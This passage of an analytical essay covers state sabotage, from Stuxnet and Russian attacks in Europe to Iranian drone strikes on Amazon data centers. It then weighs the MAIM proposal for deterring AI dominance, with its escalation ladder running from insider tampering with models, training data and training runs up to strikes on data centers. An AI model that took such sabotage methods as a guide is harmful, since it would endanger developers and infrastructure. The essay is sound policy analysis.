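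The campaign also failed to prevent war, though it may have postponed it. Whether it was a failure depends on its purpose. Stuxnet's makers reportedly wanted to buy time for negotiations, which did produce an agreement, but Trump withdrew from it in 2018. Another covert operation may have contributed to his withdrawal. Earlier that year, Israeli agents had stolen Iran's archive of past weapons work from a warehouse near Tehran. Ben Taleblu cites a later statement attributed to Hassan Rouhani, Iran's president at the time, that Israel showed the secrets to Trump, which led him to abandon the agreement. Ben Taleblu thinks Washington had several reasons.

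Covert action may also have prepared the way for the war, partly by practical means. Iran counted on Hezbollah to punish Israel for any attack on Iranian nuclear sites, and the pager operation helped to disable Hezbollah nine months before Israel attacked. Israeli agents had also smuggled drones into Iran, and in June 2025 they used them against air defenses and missile launchers while Israeli aircraft were on their way. The commander who spoke to the *Post* said planning for the killings had taken years.

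Sabotage may also have helped lead to the war by provoking Iran. After the attacks of 2020 and 2021, Iran enriched uranium to higher levels and restricted inspectors, and its enemies later cited both as grounds for bombing. But these attacks explain only part of Iran's stockpile. Iran responded to a critical IAEA resolution in November 2024 by announcing that it would quadruple its monthly output of uranium enriched to 60%.

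A competing explanation for Israel's 2025 attack on Iran does not involve sabotage. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* describes Iranian deterrence as resting on allied militias, missiles and the ability to build a bomb. In the first months after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Iranian leaders probably saw the nuclear program as an asset, and officials threatened for the first time to build weapons if enemies crossed certain lines. Then the militias and missiles proved weaker than expected, so Iran came to depend more on the nuclear option just as its enemies gained a better chance to destroy it. On this account, Israel attacked because attacking had become more urgent and less dangerous.

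The choice of targets helps somewhat in deciding between these explanations. Stuxnet attacked centrifuges, which makes sense for someone who wants to delay enrichment. Pagers and air defenses play no part in making a bomb, and disabling them mainly helps someone who is about to fight. The sabotage of 2007 to 2010 therefore fits postponement, though the targets don't prove it, and the operations of 2024 and 2025 fit preparation.

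Israeli and Iranian archives that are still closed could settle more of these questions. If Israeli cabinet records show that ministers shelved plans for an air raid in 2010 or 2012 after hearing reports of broken centrifuges, sabotage postponed the war, but if ministers gave way to American objections, it probably did not. Mossad files would show when the agency recruited the agents it used in June 2025, and whether it first wanted them for sabotage or for war. Iranian records could show whether leaders would have enriched uranium to 60% without the explosion at Natanz.

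### What the law forbids

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the use of force, but Article 51 allows self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force amount to armed attacks. A state can therefore suffer an illegal use of force without gaining the right to respond with force. It may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make the wrongdoer stop, such as suspending a treaty obligation. The United States maintains instead that any illegal use of force can justify self-defense.

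A separate rule forbids intervention, even without force. The same judgment defined intervention as coercing a state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself. A government's choice to develop nuclear power within the Non-Proliferation Treaty is arguably such a matter. Secret sabotage is hard to classify as coercion, because coercion normally means making someone choose differently, and a government that blames its own engineers has not been presented with a choice. Sabotage could still count as coercion on the grounds that breaking the machines takes the choice away.

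Lawyers have applied these rules most fully to cyberattacks. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013) contains the views of about 20 experts, convened by a NATO-backed research center in Estonia, on how existing law applied. It is not binding, but officials and scholars often cite it. To judge whether a cyber operation counted as force, the experts compared its scale and effects with those of physical operations that would. They considered factors such as how severe and direct the harm was, how quickly it followed and whether a military was involved.

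By that test they agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force, since it physically damaged centrifuges as a planted bomb might have done. They disagreed about whether it was also an armed attack, which would have allowed Iran to strike back. Some thought the damage was enough to make it one, unless the attackers could justify it as self-defense against a coming attack. The test gives a different result for fast16, which falsified the results of calculations without breaking any machinery. An attack that wastes a year of an engineer's work may therefore be harder to call a use of force than one that breaks a cheap rotor.

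The UN has a more specific but weaker rule on infrastructure. In 2015 a group of governmental experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on all members to follow them. Under one of them, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure serving the public. The norm covers only activity contrary to a state's "obligations under international law", so a state that considers its sabotage lawful can also consider itself in compliance. Each government also decides which of its own infrastructure is critical. Natanz supplied no electricity, so the norm might not have protected it even if read generously.

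The rules on sabotage change once a war begins. In *Intelligence Wars* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Ken Watkin, formerly the Canadian military's most senior lawyer, points out that international law does not prohibit sabotage as such in armed conflict. The Fourth Geneva Convention mentions sabotage in two articles but never defines it. Soldiers are immune from prosecution for sabotage if they otherwise follow the laws of war. Watkin proposes a broad definition that would include obstruction and cyber operations as well as physical destruction.

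Particular methods can still be illegal. Watkin writes that judging operations such as the pager attack requires carefully examining perfidy, the crime of killing or wounding an enemy by abusing his trust in a legal protection. A treaty that binds Israel also bans booby traps made to look like harmless portable objects and specifically built to contain explosives. Critics say that describes the pagers exactly. Defenders reply that Israel sold them to an armed group for its members, so each was likely to injure a fighter. But Hezbollah also employs civilians, and an exploding pager can injure anyone nearby.

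Scientists are civilians, and an army may attack civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The Red Cross's 2009 guidance generally treats weapons research as too remote from combat to count as direct participation. A state that openly kills scientists during a war may therefore be breaking the law, even though war makes many other attacks lawful.

### Whether hiding a violation protects the rule

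The political scientist Michael Poznansky thinks international law is one reason governments sometimes go to great trouble to conceal acts that their rivals will probably discover. In *In the Shadow of International Law* (2020), he studied American attempts to change foreign governments after the UN Charter made non-intervention a formal rule. The United States tended to invade openly when it had a legal excuse, such as danger to its citizens or a request from a regional body, as in the Dominican Republic in 1965 and Grenada in 1983. It acted covertly when it had none, as in Cuba in 1961 and Chile in the early 1970s. Acting covertly at least treated the rule as one that mattered, while breaking it openly would have exposed American leaders as hypocrites and made their other commitments less believable.

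Andris Banka and Adam Quinn reach a gloomier conclusion in *Killing Norms Softly* (2018), an article on American drone strikes. They argue that quasi-secrecy, in which a government neither fully hides its actions nor fully admits them, eroded the norm against assassination more smoothly than an open challenge would have. The United States had long rejected assassination, and in July 2001 its ambassador to Israel publicly condemned Israel's killings of Palestinian militants as extrajudicial. After the attacks of September 11, the United States began such killings itself. For about a decade, the press reported the strikes and officials leaked flattering details, but the government avoided a formal defense. By the time Obama's officials defended the policy openly, the public was used to it.

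Both arguments can explain why Israel did not acknowledge killing Iranian scientists between 2010 and 2020, but they differ about when a government will stop hiding what it does. Poznansky's reasoning implies that it will stop when it has a legal excuse, while Banka and Quinn's implies that it will stop when its audience no longer objects.

In June 2025 Israel told the UN Security Council that it had attacked Iran to stop an imminent threat to its existence. Offering this excuse fits Poznansky's argument, and so does the timing, since Israel and Iran had openly exchanged fire the year before. In the *Nicaragua* case the court reasoned that a state which breaks a rule while claiming an exception confirms the rule. But the exception Israel claimed was very wide. The traditional standard for striking first, which comes from a dispute between the United States and Britain in the 1840s, requires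 a need for self-defense that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". In May 2025 the IAEA had reported a growing stockpile but no evidence of a systematic weapons program. If a stockpile alone justifies an attack, the ban on force would protect few advanced nuclear programs in countries whose neighbors distrust them.

Foreign reactions favor Banka and Quinn's account. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid on Osirak in 1981 but adopted no resolution condemning Israel in June 2025. The G7 leaders affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, and Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that Israel was doing "dirty work" for others. The Obama administration condemned the killing of a scientist in 2012, whereas Trump joined the campaign in which Israel killed 14 scientists.

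This comparison has several weaknesses. The United States chose not to veto a resolution in 1981, but it could veto one in 2025. Iran had far fewer friends among Western governments than Iraq had in 1981, and the IAEA's board had declared Iran in breach of its obligations the day before the attack. Many Arab and Muslim governments condemned Israel. Most statements also addressed the attack as a whole, so they do not show what governments thought of the assassinations. Poznansky's argument accounts well for Israel's decision to offer a legal case, but not for why such a weak case did so little damage to Israel's relations with its allies. Years of half-secret killing are plausibly part of the reason.

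### Russian sabotage in Europe

Russia's campaign is a second test, because Russia still denies everything. Meduza's *‘There has to be a cost’* (2025) cites a study by Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Jones counted 12 Russian attacks in Europe in 2023, four times as many as in 2022, and 34 in 2024. The attacks included warehouse explosions, cut undersea cables and assassinations. In the first half of 2025, only four acts or attempts qualified as sabotage, according to Rick Chersicla, a US Army strategist writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative.

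These totals include only incidents that the researchers could verify and attribute, so they are probably too low. They are also small enough that a few successful investigations could change the trend.

The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, has called the accusations "empty and ephemeral", but few Western officials believe him. Russian intelligence often recruits petty criminals over messaging apps, which makes each act a little harder to trace. One recruit, Dylan Earl, worked for a handler he had never met and helped to burn down a London warehouse holding goods for Ukraine. The pattern is clearer across the attacks as a group, because the targets tend to have some connection with aid to Ukraine. Jones found no attacks in Hungary or Serbia, whose governments were friendlier to Moscow.

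Russia's behavior fits Poznansky's pattern, but fear of retaliation would also explain its denials, and more simply. Russia invaded Ukraine openly and offered a legal justification, however poor, while it denies attacks on NATO members, for which it has no justification. NATO members have promised to defend one another against armed attack, and they would find it harder to avoid responding if Russia admitted the attacks. Respect for a rule would produce the same denials, so they don't show whether Russia is respecting a rule or fears retaliation.

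Chersicla's assessment partly supports Banka and Quinn. He thinks Russia may want its attacks to become an accepted part of life, and he advises defense planners to treat state-sponsored sabotage as "part of the new normal". Such advice from an officer on the targeted side suggests that expectations have changed. But he also wants NATO to declare sabotage an offensive action, and European governments have continued to prosecute saboteurs and expel Russian spies, which suggests that they still regard sabotage as an offense even as they get used to it.

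Erosion of the rules also does not explain why attacks fell in 2025, since one would expect more of them if denied attacks were steadily becoming more acceptable. Chersicla suggests that expulsions and better policing may have helped, or that Russia held back while Trump was mediating over Ukraine. Jones pointed out that the campaign avoided American targets that year, after including American bases in 2024. Russia seems to have adjusted its sabotage to the diplomatic situation, which suggests that it still expected the attacks to hurt it politically.

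### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, the day after the American and Israeli attack, Iran hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates with Shahed-136 drones. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* describes severe fires, power cuts and further damage as firefighters put out the flames. A drone that came down nearby damaged a third center, in Bahrain. It is unclear whether Iran aimed at that building, and according to one account the damage came from the debris of a drone that the defenders had shot down.

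Amazon divides each cloud region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at the same time. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, considered this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider. Banks, payment services and delivery apps across the Gulf stopped working properly. On April 30 Amazon was still telling customers that the UAE region could not reliably run their applications.

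Amazon first reported that "objects" had struck a data center and caused sparks and fire, and named drones only the next day, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Iran's Fars news agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain center "to identify the role of these centers in supporting the enemy's military". In *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, RUSI, a British defense institute, judges it highly likely that the strikes in the UAE were deliberate too. Another Iranian agency then published a list of "legitimate targets" that included Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia.

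The justification has some basis. A civilian building becomes a lawful target if its use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) notes that the American military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including an AI model for some intelligence tasks. But that does not establish that it ran any of this work in these three buildings. An attacker must also do what it can to verify a target's role before firing, and Iran said it attacked to find out what that role was. Even if the buildings were valid targets, Iran would have had to weigh the military gain against the expected harm to civilians.

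Iran's later justifications were further from the law because they appealed to retaliation, whereas whether a data center is a lawful target depends on how it is used. The Revolutionary Guards presented another claimed strike on Amazon in Bahrain as a response to assassinations, and threatened the companies on their list with worse if the killings continued, according to Ynet News' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. On July 21 they said cruise missiles had "destroyed" Amazon's main data infrastructure there. They called this retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*, which appears to describe the same claim.

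The Guards nonetheless treated the two as equivalent, and used damage to one country's civilian technology as a reason to damage another's. The UAE and Bahrain, which suffered much of the damage, had neither killed Iran's scientists nor bombed Darkhovin. Nuclear plants outside Iran were also at risk. Grossi (2026) told the IAEA's board that on May 17 a drone damaged an electrical installation at the UAE's Barakah power station, which had to switch to diesel generators.

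The reaction to the March strikes came mostly from lawyers, analysts and the technology industry. The Gulf governments were facing attacks on many other targets at the time, so they made no separate response that would show how seriously they took an attack on a data center. About a month later Iran named more companies, including Apple, Meta and Palantir, and threatened a $30 billion Stargate AI data center in the UAE. It did not carry out that threat, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*.

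The Guards' claims about Bahrain also reverse the usual pattern of deniability, in which a saboteur disowns attacks it has carried out. In July they took credit for an attack that nobody else had confirmed. Euronews' *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported at the time that Amazon and officials in Bahrain and the United States had not responded to the announcement. Amazon's public status page recorded no new damage.

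## The proposal to sabotage AI projects, 2025 to 2026

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the Americans Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) predicted that rivals would sabotage any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance. They proposed that governments turn this danger into a deterrent by deliberately keeping one another's AI projects open to attack. This original statement of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) appeared a year before Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and at the time Wang ran Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies.

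Others had already suggested attacking data centers. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), refers to a 2023 *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder. He wanted countries to agree to halt frontier AI and to be willing to bomb a data center that broke the agreement. His proposal used an open threat to enforce a treaty, whereas MAIM can begin without a treaty and starts with covert attacks.

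### Why a rival's lead might look like a threat to survival

The proposal starts from what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research completely and design their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country that achieved this could leap ahead to superintelligence. The country might then field new weapons faster than anyone could copy them, including missile defenses and cyberweapons that made its rivals' nuclear arsenals useless. It might also lose control of its AI, which would endanger allies as well as rivals. A promise of peaceful use would do little to reassure rivals, because Russia, for example, would have no reason to believe one from the United States.

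In 2025, Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney doubted that one country would get so far ahead. They estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States and saw no sudden jumps in capability. They also thought that nuclear powers could probably protect their weapons well enough to retaliate against a country with superintelligence.

A reader defending MAIM replied in the comments that a short lead could still produce a large gap if progress sped up. A six-month lead would make the leader's systems about 1.4 times as capable as a rival's if capability doubled every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubled every month. So the case for sabotage depends on a forecast of how fast recursive self-improvement would go, which nobody can check until it begins.

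### The ladder from spying to war

Hendrycks and his co-authors arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder, a series of steps from mild to severe.

| Step | What it could involve | What the rival would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finding out what a project is doing and where it is vulnerable | Nothing, if it goes well |
| Covert sabotage | Insiders tampering with a model or its training data; hackers quietly degrading a training run | A disappointing model |
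| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data center's cooling or power supply | An obvious attack |
| Physical strike | Destroying data centers | An act of war |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening things unrelated to AI | A conflict about much more than AI |

The proposal compares the covert step to Stuxnet. The basic purpose of this step is to hold a project back without a visible attack, so that leaders have something to try before missiles. MIRI points out that escalating in steps also gives the rival a chance to back down and lets an attacker who doubts that mild methods will work test them before using harsher ones.

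Hendrycks and Khoja also write that escalating interventions would show a state's growing discomfort and its willingness to go further, and that where other communication had failed, the state would use the early attacks to signal that its rival had crossed a line. This aim conflicts with delaying a project covertly, because developers whose model trains badly for no apparent reason lose time without learning that another state objects.

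### Measures to keep the threat stable

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which either superpower could answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM it threatens to sabotage a project before it is finished. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja instead compared MAIM to American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear program. Five months later, the United States and Iran were at war.

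Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to keep states from escalating by mistake. Governments would explain which projects they considered destabilizing and how they would respond, and would learn to distinguish those projects from data centers that only run consumer services. They would develop better cyberattacks so that leaders were less tempted to use missiles. They would build large data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that a strike would kill fewer people. Over time, inspections would replace some spying.

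States would also have to avoid protecting their projects too well. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening AI development in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. This may conflict with the strategy's aim of keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, because security weak enough for a foreign intelligence service to breach may also be weak enough for criminals.

### Warning a rival while hiding the attack

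Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), governments would both warn rivals of sabotage and carry it out in secret. Deterrence requires the rival to know what the threat is and what would trigger it, but deniable sabotage works best against a rival that does not expect it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage can deter whether or not anyone can trace the sabotage. They are right up to a point. Suppose Southland values a breakthrough at 100 and an ordinary AI program, without a recursion, at 30. If it attempts the breakthrough, there is an 80% chance that sabotage will ruin the project. The attempt is then worth 20 (0.2 × 100), so Southland does better to settle for the ordinary program, even if it doesn't know who the saboteur would be.

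But Southland needs to believe that its ordinary program will be left alone. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will ruin that program too, the program is worth only 15, and Southland will gamble on the breakthrough. With these numbers, the threat no longer deters Southland once it puts the risk to its ordinary program above one in three. Routine breakdowns could easily make it suspect sabotage.

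A government could try to get around the problem by announcing the policy without admitting to individual acts. It would say publicly that it will not tolerate an intelligence recursion, and say nothing when a foreign training run fails. The rival would know about the threat in advance, but its leaders could still treat a failure as an accident if they wanted to avoid a conflict.

This would solve only part of the problem. The announcement would make its author the obvious suspect, which would make its denials less believable. It would also prompt the rival to check its training runs more carefully, which would make quiet tampering harder.

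Israel has come closest to such a policy. After bombing Osirak in 1981, Begin declared that Israel would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction, and Israel then carried out many of its later attacks without acknowledging them. Syria built al-Kibar in secret despite the warning. Iran dispersed its centrifuges and put some of them under a mountain. Other governments may have been deterred from starting a program, but in the known cases the warning encouraged concealment more than restraint.

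A private confession to the victim's government would make the trigger clearer, but it would be harder to keep secret if the target were an AI project rather than a state's reactor. The government would have to tell a company to change its plans, and the company's staff, investors and customers might want to know why.

### Whether a state would dare, and whether it would work

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD work, including a clear line, visible attacks, a known attacker and a retaliatory strike that was almost certain to succeed. They find that MAIM lacks most of these conditions. They also argue that a state could be deterred from sabotage, because they read the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review as leaving open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and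 if Washington expects them to, it can ignore their threats of sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that comparisons with MAD miss the point, because MAIM does not require anyone to survive a first strike and hit back. They add that intelligence services and military hackers need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects and prepare attacks on them, since that is already their job. This argument is convincing for the two lowest steps of the ladder but has little bearing on the higher ones. If a rival thinks the higher steps are a bluff, it will take covert sabotage as a warning only of more covert sabotage.

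The two sides also disagree about whether an attack would succeed. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer can rebuild a data center or move its training elsewhere, and may eventually spread the work over many sites or put it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centers are too big and too hot to bury easily, that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax, and that fixing these weaknesses would take effort away from the race.

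MIRI expects sabotage to delay projects without stopping them. In tabletop exercises about a race to superintelligence, the teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both carried on at a slower pace. David Abecassis, who wrote the critique, had not yet seen an exercise in which sabotage or even missile strikes halted AI development. He acknowledges that the sample is small, and the results also depend on what the organizers assumed about sabotage. Still, the exercises suggest how MAIM's covert step could become routine without deterring anyone.

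### What a rival would gain by giving in

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary published the same month as the proposal, questioned whether even a believable threat would deter a state. It argued that a state would lose its program whether it halted the work itself or suffered a successful attack, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid the attack.

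This objection is strongest if the threat covers all advanced AI. In the Southland example, restraint was worthwhile because giving in still left Southland with a program worth 30. If Southland had to give up everything, restraint would be worth nothing, and even a 20% chance of a breakthrough would be attractive. MAIM's supporters therefore have good reason to aim the threat at a recursion and leave the rest of the industry alone.

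The objection returns if sabotage only delays a breakthrough. Suppose a sabotaged breakthrough arrives late and is worth 60 instead of nothing. Attempting the breakthrough is then worth 68 (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60), more than twice the value of the ordinary program. To dissuade Southland, the saboteur would have to threaten further harm worth at least 48 with each attack. MIRI likewise concludes that threats against the AI project alone would probably be too weak, so states would be driven to threaten things outside it, with a much higher risk of war.

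Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to build superintelligence. The rival would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might choose less risky methods. If it hardened its data centers and refused to negotiate, other states would have ample proof of its hostile intentions. The first two effects are plausible, though they would do more to slow a race than to deter it. The third is doubtful, because a peaceful company would also harden its data centers if a foreign government threatened to sabotage it.

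Rehman and his co-authors also called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the one coercing others, and that sabotage would be self-defense. They expect norms to change as officials understand the danger, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. The law on self-defense is much narrower than this, as Israel's critics pointed out in 2025. Their prediction about norms may still prove right, since governments have become more tolerant of attacks on nuclear programs.

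### Knowing when to attack

A government willing and able to sabotage a recursion would still have to recognize one. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold describes four obstacles to doing so.

Chips, computing power and data centers are the easiest to count, but progress also comes from better algorithms, model designs and uses of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Progress may also come too quickly for spies to report it in time, and the work is spread among many companies and sites. Spying can itself cause a crisis, since an agent close enough to monitor a project can also steal from it.

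Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that China was rushing toward superintelligence, or that it might miss a new model design. False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose that 10 of 200 large projects are attempts at a recursion, and that an intelligence service recognizes 90% of the real attempts but wrongly flags 10% of the other projects. It would flag 9 real attempts and 19 ordinary projects, so about a third of its alarms would be correct.

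If an alarm turns out to be false, spoiling a training run does less harm than bombing a building, which is a good argument for putting covert sabotage low on the escalation ladder. But having that option also makes false alarms more likely to lead to an attack, because leaders will ask for less proof before they approve something small and deniable.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information is dangerous but say this would be true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They add that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Inspections could then give states better information. MIRI considers this last step circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage but need the inspections to know when the threat applies. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence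 can start with spying and develop into verification, but states would then depend on spies in the early years, when mistakes are most likely.

They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested where that limit is. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian pilots, who have to guess what would make a NATO country shoot them down. In both examples, however, the forbidden act, such as causing a blackout, is easy to recognize once it happens. Automated research is harder to recognize because it can grow in small steps, as MIRI expects.

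The deepest disagreement is over what governments would do without a doctrine. Hendrycks and Khoja think frightened states would attack one another's projects anyway, so rules for sabotage would make a bad situation safer. Mazarr sees little sign of such fear. American officials think they are ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If he is right, announcing MAIM would create a danger that does not yet exist. Rehman and his co-authors warn that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

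### Mutual sabotage as a game

Philip Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), another RAND paper, uses game theory to study the same rivalry. It begins with a single round between the United States and China, modeled as a prisoner's dilemma. Both economies grow more if the two countries cooperate than if they sabotage each other. But each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so they end up sabotaging each other.

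The numbers in this table are invented, but they have the ranking that defines a prisoner's dilemma. The American payoff comes first in each pair.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, it gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by cooperating. China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and get 1 each.

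Repeating a prisoner's dilemma often makes cooperation possible, because each side can punish the other in later rounds. Suppose both countries cooperate until one sabotages the other, and then both sabotage forever. Let *w* be how much each country values the next round compared with the present one. Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − *w*), while sabotaging now is worth 4 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation is at least as good when *w* is one-third or more, which is an easy condition to meet.

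Root finds that repetition instead makes the rivalry worse, as do two other features he adds, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that follow from an AGI breakthrough. The invented numbers show how such weapons can undo the usual benefit of repetition. If sabotaging a trusting rival brings a breakthrough worth 20 instead of 4, cooperation is at least as good only when *w* is about 0.89 or more. If the winner can also prevent any later punishment, future rounds may not matter. The simple game also leaves out deniability, which makes cooperation harder because a country whose training run fails cannot be sure whether its partner has cheated.

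Cooperation becomes possible again when Root includes risks that both countries share, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI or loss of control over it. If both countries in the table lose 2 whenever either stops cooperating, sabotaging a cooperative rival brings 2 instead of 4, less than the 3 from cooperating. But if China sabotages, the United States still prefers to sabotage too, because that brings −1 instead of −2. The countries can settle into mutual cooperation or mutual sabotage, depending on what each expects of the other.

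The game is both a partial defense of MAIM and a warning to its supporters. They hope the threat of sabotage will sustain mutual restraint, but in Root's first game the two countries sabotage each other because restraint has failed. Shared risks can change that by making the race less attractive. Governments might be able to act on those risks without threatening anybody.

### How likely leaders are to act

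Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later review of the debate, roughly estimates the odds that rivals will use sabotage to slow a race. He assumes that the United States is ahead and gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will attack American AI projects seriously enough to delay them by at least six months. If it does attack, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%.

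These are personal estimates, but they separate questions that people often treat as one. Delaney thinks sabotage is more likely than success. His figures imply a 42% chance that China attacks (0.7 × 0.6) and, if it does, a 40% chance that the United States does not back down. His list of covert methods includes hiring American criminals to cut cables or damage a data center's power connection, much as Russia has recruited petty criminals in Europe.

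Burdette and Demelash considered preventive war in general and thought it unlikely. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, quotes their finding that the danger is greatest if leaders believe AGI will bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", especially if they also expect change to be fast and the first country to stay ahead. Uncertainty could make leaders either more afraid of a rival's project or less willing to take a large risk over it.

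This finding is uncomfortable for anyone promoting MAIM, because the threat works only if officials in both countries are convinced that a rival's superintelligence would be catastrophic for them. Delaney accordingly suggests that people who favor MAIM might try to increase China's concern about the race. Burdette and Demelash associate similar beliefs with preventive attack. Import AI describes a broader dilemma, since explaining powerful AI to policymakers could make them more aggressive, while keeping them uninformed seems irresponsible. MAIM would give alarmed leaders an option less destructive than war, but their alarm could still lead them to war.

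### Restraint, assurance and resilience

Under Mazarr's alternative, the United States and China would formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress, and the United States would make this part of its official doctrine. The two countries would work together on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and would show restraint in using their own new capabilities. Mazarr does not expect promises to be enough between governments that trust each other so little, so he would add better intelligence on foreign AI programs and enough investment to keep the United States from falling far behind.

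The most important part of Mazarr's plan is resilience, the ability to keep working through an attack and recover from it. The United States would disperse, conceal and defend its data centers and build spare capacity, so that no rival could expect to disable its AI industry in a single attack. It would also strengthen its infrastructure and cybersecurity against all AI-related dangers. Mazarr argues that this is closer than MAIM to what kept the peace in the Cold War, when neither superpower could expect to launch a first strike without suffering retaliation.

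Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop a similar idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Their strategy would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defenses against whatever weapons a rival's AI might produce, so that the United States could avoid disaster however the AI race went. It does not aim to win the race or slow it. Another RAND analysis adds an incentive, suggesting that a country that lost the race could still pull ahead later if it managed the risks and recovered from accidents better than the winner.

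Unlike sabotage, resilience does not require a country to know exactly what its rivals are doing or when a breakthrough is near. It also helps against criminals and accidents. But it conflicts directly with MAIM because it protects the data centers that MAIM keeps vulnerable. A government that feared a rival's AI project would not be reassured if the rival moved it to hidden, hardened sites. Mazarr's own plan has some of this tension, because it calls for both transparency and concealment.

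His pledge against preemption would also be hard to verify. A country could easily notice an air strike that broke the pledge, but covert sabotage might go undetected or look like a fault. A country could therefore break the pledge in secret, or its partner might wrongly suspect it of doing so. The two sides would need a method they both trusted for investigating failed training runs, and companies would be reluctant to open their most valuable systems to a foreign inspector.

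Sarah Kreps, who earlier studied the firebreak between cyberattacks and conventional war, argues instead that accelerating AGI development could improve stability. Her paper, "Racing Toward Clarity", appears in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). If the greatest danger is not knowing what a rival is about to achieve, a shorter period of uncertainty might be safer. But a faster race would leave less time for inspections and for finding out whether a failed training run was an accident before deciding how to respond.

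## What sabotage could do to a large computing project

Supporters of MAIM liken its covert step to Stuxnet, but the differences between a data center and an enrichment plant change what sabotage can achieve. The table compares Natanz at the time of Stuxnet with a leading AI project today.

| | Natanz around 2010 | A leading AI project in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Old-fashioned centrifuges that Iran built itself | Chips and power equipment from outside suppliers, some with long waiting lists |
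| Sites | One working plant and a second under construction | Often several data centers |
| Saved progress | Enriched uranium, which nobody can copy | Computer files, which the owner can copy |
| Ordinary failures | Up to 10% of centrifuges a year | An interruption every few minutes or hours in the largest runs |
| Owner and inspector | The state owned the plant and the IAEA inspected it | Private companies own the machines, and no international agency inspects them |

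### Spare machines and distant sites

Unlike Iran, AI companies have to buy replacements for broken machines, but they keep spares, so they can easily absorb small losses. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, keeps spares ready to join a training run. By the paper's calculation, a run on 1,024 machines needs only four spares to cover 99% of cases.

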